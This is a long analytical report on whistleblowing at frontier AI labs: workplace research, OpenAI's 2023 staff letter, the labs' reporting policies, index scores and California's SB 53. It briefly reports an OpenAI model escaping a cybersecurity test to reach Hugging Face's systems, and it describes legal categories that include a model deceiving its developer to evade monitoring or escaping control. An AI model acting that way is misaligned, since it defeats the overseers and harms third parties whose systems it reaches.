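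A correlation between having friends at work and speaking up can't show which came first, since outspoken people may simply make more friends. Ng and Lucianetti (2018), in *Are embedded employees active or passive?*, got closer to an answer by surveying 267 employees of Italian organisations three times over eight months. People who came to feel more tied to their employer also reported speaking up more. Earlier ties predicted later speaking up, but earlier speaking up did not predict later ties. Part of the effect came through a growing interest in learning, but that part was not distinguishable from zero among people who increasingly wanted to change employers, a group that may include many lab staff.

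The result also seems to hold for warnings, which are riskier than suggestions. *The Inhibitory Effect of Perceived Organizational Politics on Employee Voice Behavior* (Liu, Zhou and Sheng, 2021) surveyed 227 employed MBA students in China. Those who saw more office politics were less embedded, and less embedded employees offered fewer suggestions and warnings. Well-connected employees may hear about problems sooner and have colleagues who will vouch for their motives.

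However, Ng and Lucianetti relied on employees' own accounts of how often they spoke up, and most of the questions they asked were about raising problems with a supervisor or encouraging colleagues to get involved. None was about going to a regulator or a journalist. An employee with many friends at a lab may be the most likely to object in a meeting. That employee may also be the least likely to object in public, but this is a guess.

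Embeddedness can also harm people in bad workplaces. *When "Embedded" Means "Stuck"* (Allen, Peltokorpi and Rubenstein, 2016) studied 597 employees in Japan and 283 in the United States. Highly embedded employees with abusive supervisors or insecure jobs were less likely to quit, but had worse health, more exhaustion and poorer sleep. Allen and colleagues also pointed out that the original measure counts a person's links but ignores their quality, so ten colleagues who would defend a critic count the same as ten who would shun one.

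### Ostracism and untested beliefs

Colleagues can punish a critic without management's help, for example by no longer inviting them to lunch or by going quiet when they join a conversation. This leaves few records, so there is much less evidence on how often it happens than on how much people fear it. *Snitches get Stitches and End up in Ditches*, a systematic review, covers what makes people willing to report wrongdoing, so it can't show how many lose friends after they report. In a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, employees most often said they stayed silent because others at work might see or label them negatively.

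Some of these fears may be wrong. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs that people take for granted and seldom test about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed people at a large corporation and found that such beliefs discouraged even helpful suggestions. Further studies found that the beliefs were widespread, and that survey measures of five of them helped explain silence at work beyond what other factors could. The five are given below as listed in the blog summary *Implicit voice theories* (2012), and the middle column contains guesses about how each might appear at a lab.

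| Belief | What a lab employee might assume | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The boss identifies with the work | Criticising a safety test will insult the manager who designed it | Ask what followed the last such criticism |
| You need solid data or a solution | A worrying pattern must wait until I can prove it | Count the early, uncertain concerns on file |
| Don't bypass the boss | Going straight to the safety committee is disloyal | Find people who did and ask how it went |
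| Don't embarrass the boss | I can't raise a new problem in a big meeting | Read the notes of recent launch reviews |
| Speaking up harms careers | People who object get worse projects | Compare their later work with their peers' |

If the checks show that a belief is correct, the lab has a problem with its managers, and reassuring the staff would be dishonest. If the belief is false, the lab may not have caused it. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes such beliefs as absorbed from dealing with authority over time, so a new hire can bring them from an earlier job.

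Detert and Edmondson also found that, in some cases, reluctance to speak "is not experienced as intense, discrete fear" (quoted by the communications publisher Ragan). In these cases, speaking seems out of place. A survey that only asks staff whether they are afraid will therefore miss some of the people who keep quiet.

### The letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, staff had written an open letter telling the directors they "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, the letter called on the whole board to resign and reinstate Altman. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

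An early count by Tech Monitor found 505 signatures. More than 700 of about 770 staff had signed by the end of Monday, and at least 725, or 94% of the company, by Tuesday, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a member of the board that had dismissed Altman, also called for the board to resign, and Altman returned within days.

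Loyalty to Altman is one explanation for the signatures, and many signatories may just have agreed with the letter. Many staff admired him or thought his removal would wreck the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, says the board failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go.

The employees also had money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that they were in the middle of a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to end in early December. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. An employee who expected to sell $500,000 of equity the following month had a good reason to sign, regardless of what they thought of him.

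Business Insider later reported that some employees had also felt social pressure to sign and that the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff, according to the technology site Wccftech. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) adds, from the same report, that staff saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving. These accounts come from a few unnamed people, so they show that some staff felt pressure but not how many.

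Pressure to sign grows as a list like this fills up. At 505 signatures, about 265 people hadn't signed, and nobody could read much into one missing name. At 725 there were about 45, few enough for a returning chief executive to go through one by one. The rule for speaking sets the value of silence at zero, which no longer works here because staying off the list had become harmful to an employee. Suppose an employee doesn't care who runs the company, so that B and M are both zero, and puts the harm from trouble with the board at 3 if they sign. They won't sign if they put the harm from colleagues' suspicion at 1, but they will if they put it at 5, even though their opinion of Altman is the same in both cases.

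Microsoft's offer also removed much of the usual social loss of resigning, because employees could expect to move together rather than leave their friends behind. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that rivals including Salesforce were also trying to recruit them. These options made it safer to threaten to leave, even for people who hoped to stay.

All three explanations predict that nearly everyone would sign, so the total can't tell them apart. Other evidence could.

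| Evidence | If staff agreed with the letter | If they wanted the sale | If they felt pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with nothing to sell | Signed as often as others | Signed less often | Signed when their team did |
| Timing | Signed soon after reading it | Those with most to sell signed first | Signed in bursts after teammates |
| A secret ballot | Support stays high | Support stays high | Support drops |
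| Views after selling | Unchanged | Less attached to Altman | Some say they didn't mean it |

The timing of signatures would be hard to interpret on its own, because the longest-serving staff probably knew Altman best and had the most equity to sell. Comparing people on the same team who had joined at different times would be better. OpenAI could do some of this if it still has the times of the signatures and its equity records from that month, but outsiders can't.

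In the letter, which is sometimes cited as evidence that OpenAI's staff are not afraid to speak, employees supported their chief executive against the directors whose job was to oversee him. An employee who agreed with the board would have had to keep their name off a list that almost all their colleagues had signed.

### How much the circles overlap

In 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former OpenAI staff, including the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the chief technology officer of its British counterpart, and senior people at Anthropic and at the outside testers METR and Apollo Research. Someone who left OpenAI at that time and wanted to stay in safety work would have met former colleagues at most of the obvious places to apply. The list doesn't show that any of them would have held criticism of OpenAI against the applicant, and some might have welcomed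 it.

There is less evidence about homes and relationships, though at least one case is on record. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director lived with two of the company's researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. Stories about shared houses and couples split between rival labs are common in the San Francisco Bay Area, but nobody appears to have measured what share of any lab's staff live with a colleague or have a partner in the field.

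There is also little testimony about the social consequences of dissent, and it conflicts. Barnes wrote that many researchers and lab employees, herself included, had felt unable to criticise labs honestly except to a few trusted people. An Anthropic employee who favours a global moratorium on AI progress has written publicly that they often say so inside the company and that doing so doesn't harm them much. They didn't expect the same at other labs. Two accounts are too few to support a conclusion, and someone who suffered serious social consequences may not want to describe them in public.

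### When ties make speaking easier

An employee with close friends outside the lab can ask them whether a situation sounds normal, stay with them after losing a job, and keep a social life if colleagues turn cold. Former colleagues are even more useful, because they understand the work and some can hire the employee. *Roots and Wings*, a study of nurses, argues that supportive networks protect people from the consequences of speaking up. This fits the research on embeddedness, but nurses rarely have to criticise their whole industry.

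Networks of former staff have helped people to act together. In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, Goldman describes how former OpenAI employees joined a public letter to California's attorney general, which called the company's plan to become a for-profit a "palpable threat" to its nonprofit mission. Former colleagues could find one another and compare what they knew, and none had to sign alone. Ties between colleagues probably made this letter easier to sign, just as they had made it hard not to sign the 2023 letter.

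The effect of an employee's social ties depends on who they are with and what those people think of dissent. Someone whose friends, partner and landlord all work at one lab has more to lose by dissenting than someone with just as many friends spread across a university, a charity and two competitors. Friends outside the lab can give only limited help, because a confidentiality agreement may stop the employee from telling them what the problem is.

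### How to ask without prying

An assessor can measure embeddedness without asking employees about their private lives, such as who lives with whom. Ng and Lucianetti had people rate statements such as "I feel tied to this organization" and "It would be difficult for me to leave". Managers handed out those surveys, but at a lab an outsider should collect the answers and report no results for groups of fewer than about ten.

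The survey should also ask why people kept quiet. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of Irish hospital doctors, separates silence that comes from fear from silence that comes from expecting nothing to change. An assessor could ask staff to think of a safety concern they didn't raise and say how far each of these statements applied:

- Nothing would have changed.
- A manager might have held it against me.
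- Colleagues I like would have been hurt or angry.
- It wasn't my place.

The first is about p, the chance of making a difference, and the second is about retaliation. Only the third is clearly about social ties. If most people at a lab choose the first, making its teams friendlier won't lead to more warnings.

For some staff, who won't trust any promise of anonymity, there is an old method called randomised response. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer yes whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer honestly, so a yes doesn't reveal anyone's true answer. If 60% of 200 people say yes, about 50 of those 60 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true rate is about 20%. This protection makes the result much less precise, with a margin of error of about 14 points compared with 6 for a direct question, so the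 method suits a whole lab better than a single team.

Surveys can also show an assessor where to look more closely. In a 2010 study summarised in Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño used a technology company's own survey to pick matched units where people did and didn't speak up, then did 89 interviews across four of them. They found that leaders two to five levels above an employee mattered, as well as the direct supervisor. An assessor who asks only about line managers could miss a research director whom everyone is afraid to disappoint.

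Someone from outside the company should do the exit interviews, ideally once at departure and again six months later, when the former employee has a new job and knows which friendships lasted. The interviewer can fairly ask, "Did concern for anyone still at the company affect what you raised?" The former employee can answer yes without naming anyone, and the interviewer shouldn't ask for names.

The best evidence would still come from comparing past critics with people who left quietly, matched by rank and date of departure. An assessor can check how long each person waited for their next job, whether that job was in AI, and whether former colleagues still publish with them. Most of this information is public, but there will be few cases. If four of six critics (67%) and ten of thirty quiet leavers (33%) left the field, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by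 chance about one time in seven. An assessor would therefore need to pool cases from several labs before concluding much from the comparison.

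## Testing the internal channels for raising concerns

Staff who expect nothing to change have little reason to report a danger, even if nobody at their lab would punish them for it. An internal channel, such as a hotline, compliance team or board committee, is meant to solve this by giving them someone to tell. In the rule for speaking, a channel that works raises p, the chance that speaking up changes the outcome, and lowers q, the chance of retaliation. If it doesn't work, it may only give managers a critic's name before anyone else has heard the criticism.

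In 95% of the retaliation cases on record at the US securities regulator, the person had first reported internally, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports lab staff who raise concerns. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because most whistleblowers report internally first, including about 75% of the regulator's successful whistleblowers in 2021. An employer also can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

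The simplest way to examine a channel is to follow one concern through it. Suppose an OpenAI engineer learns that a vice-president ended a safety test early so a model could ship on time.

### One concern under two OpenAI policies

In October 2024, five months after the row over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal policy on raising concerns. The three-page policy let staff go to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports (OpenAI, 2024). The company would investigate reports it classified as alleged misconduct, but it would send those it classified as concerns about "business or policy decisions", including launches, to the teams in charge of the subject. The engineer's report could therefore have ended up with the people who had cut the test short.

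On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced this with a 13-page version that treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct. It defines a safety concern as any good-faith worry that the company's models or products could harm customers, other people or society (OpenAI, 2026).

| Step | October 2024 | January 2026, misconduct | January 2026, AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Manager, HR, Legal or Integrity Line | The same, plus Compliance and security investigators | Colleagues and managers first, then Compliance or Integrity Line |
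| First reply | No deadline | Aim of 2 business days | No deadline |
| Who looks into it | Investigators for misconduct, the responsible team for business decisions | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject experts |
| What the reporter hears | Feedback "case-by-case" | An update within 30 days, barring "extenuating circumstances" | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline |
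| Who tells the board | The company sends some categories to the Audit Committee | The company may notify the Audit Committee | Compliance may go to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Later check for retaliation | None | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for some kinds of case | None |

The deadlines are an improvement, but they don't cover safety concerns. For those, Compliance asks whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. If they did, it may conclude that the matter was a business decision and take no further action. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

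There is a case for this, because experts often disagree about safety and a compliance officer can't easily judge whether a test needed another week. But the process is least able to deal with a complaint like the engineer's, that the right decision-maker had all the facts and still made a dangerous decision.

It is also unclear which track would handle the report. OpenAI gives breaches of its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern, but it classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The shortened test could be either, depending on whether the vice-president knew about the rule, and the engineer probably doesn't know that. A reviewer should find out who chooses the track and whether the reporter can object.

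Neither version sets out a separate route for complaints about executives. Under the 2026 policy, the company checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, but the investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". That might be the chief executive if the complaint is about a vice-president, but it isn't obvious who it would be if the complaint is about the chief executive. Compliance can take a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy doesn't tell staff how to contact the committee themselves. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to that committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in October 2026, after OpenAI had dismissed them.

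The engineer can stay anonymous while exchanging messages with OpenAI through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI states that it can't see the metadata that would identify the sender. The 2024 policy also banned staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters, but the main text of the new policy doesn't. The promise not to share a named reporter's identity without consent appears only in the appendix for the European Union, so an engineer in Dublin has a clearer promise than one in San Francisco. These protections do little if only four people knew that the test had ended early, because the content of the report would narrow the possible senders to those four.

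Another difficulty is that the teams that handle reports of misconduct also handle leaks, which OpenAI counts as misconduct. When it announced the new policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids unless the law protects the disclosure. Someone who has discussed a problem with an outside tester, and isn't sure how much they were allowed to say, may not want to tell Compliance about the conversation.

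In September 2026, OpenAI added another process. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which its models behave in unexpected or worrying ways, and OpenAI published six such cases with it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described the framework as a new way to report safety issues internally. It should help an engineer who sees a model misbehave, but seems less suited to a complaint about a vice-president.

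### Anthropic's narrower policy, and the ones nobody can read

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its policies covering other kinds of misconduct were unpublished. Staff can report anonymously through a platform run by NAVEX, an outside company. According to AIWI, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. This is clearer than OpenAI's arrangement because employees know in advance who will read a complaint about the person in charge. But both recipients are executives rather than independent directors.

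Because of its narrow scope, staff can use the channel to report a broken promise, but it isn't designed for objections to the promise's removal. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, carrying on without adequate safeguards no longer broke that commitment. An employee who thought the change was reckless would have needed another channel to object.

Anthropic also promised to "measure and verify compliance" with the policy, using internal and external reviews. AIWI thought this was the first public commitment by a frontier lab to monitor its own channel, though it had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

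In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as labs that had not published their policies, and none of them appears to have published a full one since. Google has a public code of conduct and several internal policies. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, because outsiders want to read the policy to learn how xAI treats those employees.

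### What the index scores measure

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored the reporting policies of eight companies. It marked each company out of 10 on 29 criteria in five groups, which covered the following:

- how people can report, and who can do so
- protection from retaliation
- the quality of investigations
- oversight of the system, such as training and outside audits
- concerns specific to AI safety

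| Company | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Oversight | AI safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

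The overall score is the average of the five unrounded group averages, so the four criteria on AI safety together count as much as the eight on channels. The companies did best on how people can report and worst on oversight of the system, where only Meta scored above zero. All eight companies scored zero for letting a reporter appeal and for watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after a case closes.

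The order of the top three means very little. Anthropic got no marks for accessibility because it hadn't yet published its policy. Full marks on that criterion alone would lift it from 4.7 to 5.0 and into first place. Full marks for the two deadlines in OpenAI's 2026 policy would lift the company to 5.6, but a marker who noticed that the deadlines don't apply to safety concerns might give far fewer marks for them.

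Some of the scores also rest on what the companies said about themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic described its protections in a survey response while its policy was still private. The institute published the survey answers, so readers can compare them with the scores and with the one full policy that was public at the time.

OpenAI scored 10 out of 10 for protecting people who go to the media after other routes have failed, but its 2024 policy, which was then in force, protected reports to government agencies and didn't mention journalists. In the survey, OpenAI had chosen the answer for full protection of outside disclosures, with a note that referred only to agencies. If the media score were changed from 10 to zero, OpenAI's overall score would fall to 4.5.

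The institute treated Google DeepMind's answers more sceptically. Google chose the most generous option on deadlines, with a reply within 7 days, a final outcome within 90 days and a right to escalate if the company missed those deadlines. But the institute gave it zero for prompt acknowledgement and 2 out of 10 for timely feedback.

xAI's answers changed within months. In July 2025 it said that management had to approve investigations and that its policy didn't provide for anonymous reports. By November, investigators could act without approval, even against senior managers, and staff could report anonymously. It had also stopped claiming to cover safety concerns that broke no law, and it no longer named any specific form of retaliation that its policy prohibited, although in July it had named five. xAI may have rewritten the policy, or two people may have read the same one differently.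 Nobody outside can tell.

An assessor can use the index as a good list of questions and treat a low score as a reason to worry. But a high score is evidence of what a company has promised, or told a survey it has promised, and the company would get the same score if nobody had ever used the channel.

### The campaign to publish policies

In July 2025, AIWI began asking labs to publish their policies for raising concerns, with more than 35 signatories, including former lab employees and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many of the people who made them later left. No frontier lab has reached Level 2. Businesses don't need to keep this information secret,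 since 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on their cases.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new document the most comprehensive from any frontier lab. AIWI and a group of outside specialists, including the convenor of the international standard on whistleblowing systems, had made 13 recommendations about the 2024 version. The new one met 8 of them at least partly, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. (OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the changes may not be AIWI's doing.)

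Most of the remaining gaps involve the company's power over staff who report concerns. Staff can't appeal, and AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the legal team, HR and the executives. It also found no sign that the promise not to retaliate binds OpenAI beyond what the law already requires, or that the company measures whether the system works. The document also lacked some commitments that California law requires, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report. AIWI judged only the document, and acknowledged that OpenAI might do some of these things without writing them down.

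Its leader, Karl Koch, sounded less hopeful by October. After OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that a lab under voluntary rules "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

Koch said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that an AI company had responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, although AIWI had offered to help the company both before and after the launch. He wouldn't name it because he was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter without naming the sender. Meta and Alphabet didn't answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies, but that is no reason to suspect either of sending it. The letter is a bad sign about the company that sent it, which was willing to use lawyers against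 a request to see its policy, but it isn't evidence about the other companies.

AIWI has also developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. AIWI has promised a report, but no results are public yet. The results will cover only people who chose to answer, who may be unusually worried or unusually interested in whistleblowing. The survey page also promises "no metadata collection" but says that AIWI monitors metadata to catch fake responses, which may deter cautious staff.

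For now, the only evidence on these channels comes from AIWI's earlier interviews and an anonymous survey. AIWI reported that a large share of the insiders it interviewed didn't know about or understand their company's system, but it gave no percentage. One person wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers would automatically find out if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, staff at that company would reveal their interest in reporting just by taking the training.

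### Why more reports can be good news

In a 2020 study, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch compared the number of internal reports companies received with the fines and lawsuits they faced. The study covered nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. More reports were associated with "fewer and lower amounts of government fines and material lawsuits", as quoted by AIWI. A board that hears of only three reports in a year may therefore be wrong to conclude that the company had only three problems.

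The likely explanation is that every large company has problems, and one that hears about them early can fix them before a regulator or court steps in. But the study can't show that the reports caused the better record, because well-run companies may both invite complaints and break fewer rules. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of the danger from an unreleased model. The study is good evidence against treating a low number of reports as reassuring, but weaker evidence that increasing the number makes a lab safer.

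An invented example shows how a low count of reported concerns can mislead. Lab A and Lab B each have 1,000 staff. In one year, Lab A's staff notice 40 serious problems and report 60% of them, or 24, while Lab B's staff notice 100 and report 10%, or 10. Lab B has two and a half times as many problems, and its managers don't know about 90 of them, yet its lower count makes it look more than twice as safe. Suppose Lab B then improves its channel, and a year later staff notice only 80 problems but report 40% of them. The lab is safer and better informed, but its count has risen to 32, and a board that looks only at the count would think something had gone badly wrong.

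To interpret the number of reports, a reviewer needs to estimate the share of problems that people report. The reviewer can do this by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they saw a serious safety problem in the past year and whether they reported it. If 60 people saw one and 6 reported it, the share is about 10%, so ten reports suggest roughly a hundred problems. This estimate is rough because several people may have seen the same problem, but it is much better than the count alone.

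### Running the test

A reviewer can test a channel in five steps, beginning with the cheapest.

The first step is to read the policy with a particular concern in mind, as with the engineer above, and write down who acts at each stage and by when. It helps to repeat this for a concern about the chief executive. Any stage where the policy uses "may" or "as appropriate" is worth checking in the later steps.

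The second is to submit a trial report. The board or its audit committee should authorise this in writing, and the people who run the channel shouldn't know about it. The report should describe a real but minor gap, such as an out-of-date test procedure, and shouldn't accuse anyone. The reviewer submits one version as misconduct and another as a safety concern, both from a personal device, and records how long each reply takes, whether it deals with the substance and whether anyone tries to identify the sender. An employee shouldn't try this alone with an invented problem, because OpenAI's policy, for one, doesn't protect people who raise concerns they know to be false.

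The reviewer should next read a random sample of closed cases. If the company mishandled 10% of its cases, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one mishandled case. The reviewer should add every case about an executive, since these will be few and matter most. Each file should show when the company replied, who made the decision, whether that person had a stake in it and what changed afterwards. If the company closed a case because it disagreed with the person who raised it, the file should include the company's reasons.

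Case files contain only the concerns that somebody logged. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which staff worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced internal security warnings back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. These employees had spoken up, so a survey that measured only whether staff felt able to raise concerns would have missed the problem. A reviewer should collect several warnings that staff sent by email or chat, and check whether any reached the official system and who answered.

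The fourth step is to find out what staff know by asking where they would send a complaint about their own director, whether they could do it anonymously and when they would expect a reply, and then comparing their answers with the policy. Asking whether they are aware of the policy is nearly useless, because people say yes to be polite. One Anthropic employee who tried this kind of test in a public discussion remembered that a channel existed but not the name of the internal link. They found the link by searching a list, then added a few easier names for it. That is a reasonably good result, but someone frightened or in a hurry might have given up.

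The last step comes a year after each report, when the reviewer compares the reporter's pay, promotion, projects and new equity with those of similar colleagues, and checks whether the person still works there. Under OpenAI's policy, the company may check after 30 to 45 days, but that is too early because a manager who wants to punish someone quietly can wait for the next pay review. The company can't track anonymous reporters this way, so the staff survey should ask people who have used the channel how the company has treated them since.

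A journalist or regulator without access can still do the first step using a published policy, and ask former staff the questions from the last two steps.

### When the channel exists only on paper

Some signs of this are visible before the full test is finished:

- The company can give the number of reports but can't name a decision that one of them changed.
- Safety concerns go back to the team that made the decision, and nobody else reviews the answer.
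- The board hears only about cases that executives choose to pass on.
- Managers find out who has asked about the channel or taken the training.
- The staff who receive reports have no technical help and no power to delay a launch.
- People who used the channel once tell colleagues not to bother.

An unused hotline isn't on the list because staff may not need it if they object openly in meetings and get answers. The reviewer can check by finding out what happened after each of the last few serious objections raised in meetings. If most got a proper answer and the people who raised them are doing well, the hotline is a backup. If people rarely objected in meetings either, the lab probably has no working channel at all.

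## Finding out what the law protects

A lab can break a promise not to punish critics, so it matters what a court would do. In the rule for speaking, legal protection lowers q, because managers who retaliate risk a lawsuit, and L, because an employee who wins gets back part of the loss. But it does this only for protected disclosures, which are reports that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making, and many warnings about AI don't qualify.

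The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, describes a patchwork of federal protections written for particular industries, including railways and food packing but not AI. Lab staff have to rely on state law, a few federal rules about other subjects, and court decisions that even lawyers find hard to predict. An employee's protection depends on who she is, what she saw, whom she tells, what she signed and what she could recover.

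Suppose an engineer at a lab in San Francisco thinks its test environment is unsafe because a model being tested could break out and attack other companies' computers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The engineer wants to warn someone before a similar escape happens at her lab, which has broken no law as far as she knows.

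### Who she is

The most important statute for lab staff is California Labor Code section 1102.5, because most frontier labs have their headquarters there. It forbids employers to punish employees who report a suspected breach of any law or regulation, either to the government or to someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. It doesn't cover contractors, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that labs often hire contractors to run safety tests, so some of the people most likely to find a danger have the least protection when they report it.

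SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, adds protection for "covered employees". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or loss, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

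It is unclear how many people this covers. A broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, because they help to prevent the theft of weights, while a narrow one includes only the team that handles catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are likely to be included, but expects that a court may have to decide. An engineer who builds test environments probably qualifies, while a colleague who noticed the flaw when using one for something else may not. The definition doesn't mention former employees.

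A reviewer can find out how the lab reads the definition. Under section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, a developer must either post a notice of these rights in the workplace or send one to every covered employee each year and get an acknowledgement. A lab that sends notices has a list of the people it thinks are covered. If the list has 30 names and 400 people work on safety and security, most of those 400 can't count on the lab to accept that the law protects them.

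### What she saw

Section 1102.5 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law, even if they turn out to be wrong. Its main gap is that it doesn't cover dangers that break no law, such as the engineer's unsafe test environment. LawAI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a model can be prompted into giving very effective help with a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids that, the section doesn't protect the tester for telling the government.

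SB 53 partly fills the gap. Covered employees can report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer has broken a law. But the risk has to be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model also has to contribute in one of three ways:

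- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The threshold concerns the size of the harm, so a risk with a higher expected loss can go unprotected while one with a lower expected loss qualifies. Suppose the engineer sees a 50% chance of a break-out that would do $300 million of damage. The expected loss is $150 million, but the damage is too small to qualify. A colleague who sees a 2% chance of a $5 billion attack, an expected loss of $100 million, may be protected if a court accepts that the risk is "foreseeable and material". A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the threshold because, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*, lost equity value isn't property damage.

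Every employee has a way around the threshold. SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It also bans materially false statements about those risks and requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. Breaking any of these rules is illegal, so section 1102.5 covers an employee who reports it, whatever her job.

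The engineer should therefore start by reading her own lab's framework. If the lab promises there to test dangerous models in isolation, and her environment isn't isolated, she may have a violation to report after all. But this works best at labs that make detailed promises. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes xAI's framework as "barebones", which would give xAI's staff less to hold the company to.

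A stock-market listing helps in a similar way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to punish employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders or breaches of the rules of the securities regulator, the SEC. Employees can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. Staff at Meta and at Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, already had it. OpenAI's staff will not have it until their company lists.

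The act doesn't cover danger as such. If Anthropic had told investors that it tests its models in secure conditions, an engineer there could report that it had misled them, provided she reasonably believed that the claim was false and that investors would care. If it had told them nothing about testing, or had warned them that tests might fail, she would have a much weaker basis for a report.

### The fight over SB 53's wording

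An earlier draft of SB 53 covered all employees and contractors at frontier labs but set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50, excluded contractors and protected only covered employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

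Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the definition of a covered employee unprecedented and said the law lacked a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies. That last criticism is only partly fair, since the law provides for injunctions and legal fees, and the rest of the Labor Code still applies. LawAI objected more to the threshold for harm. New York protects reports of serious danger to even one person, whereas the wording of SB 53 suggests that a risk of 49 deaths isn't serious enough to report to the government.

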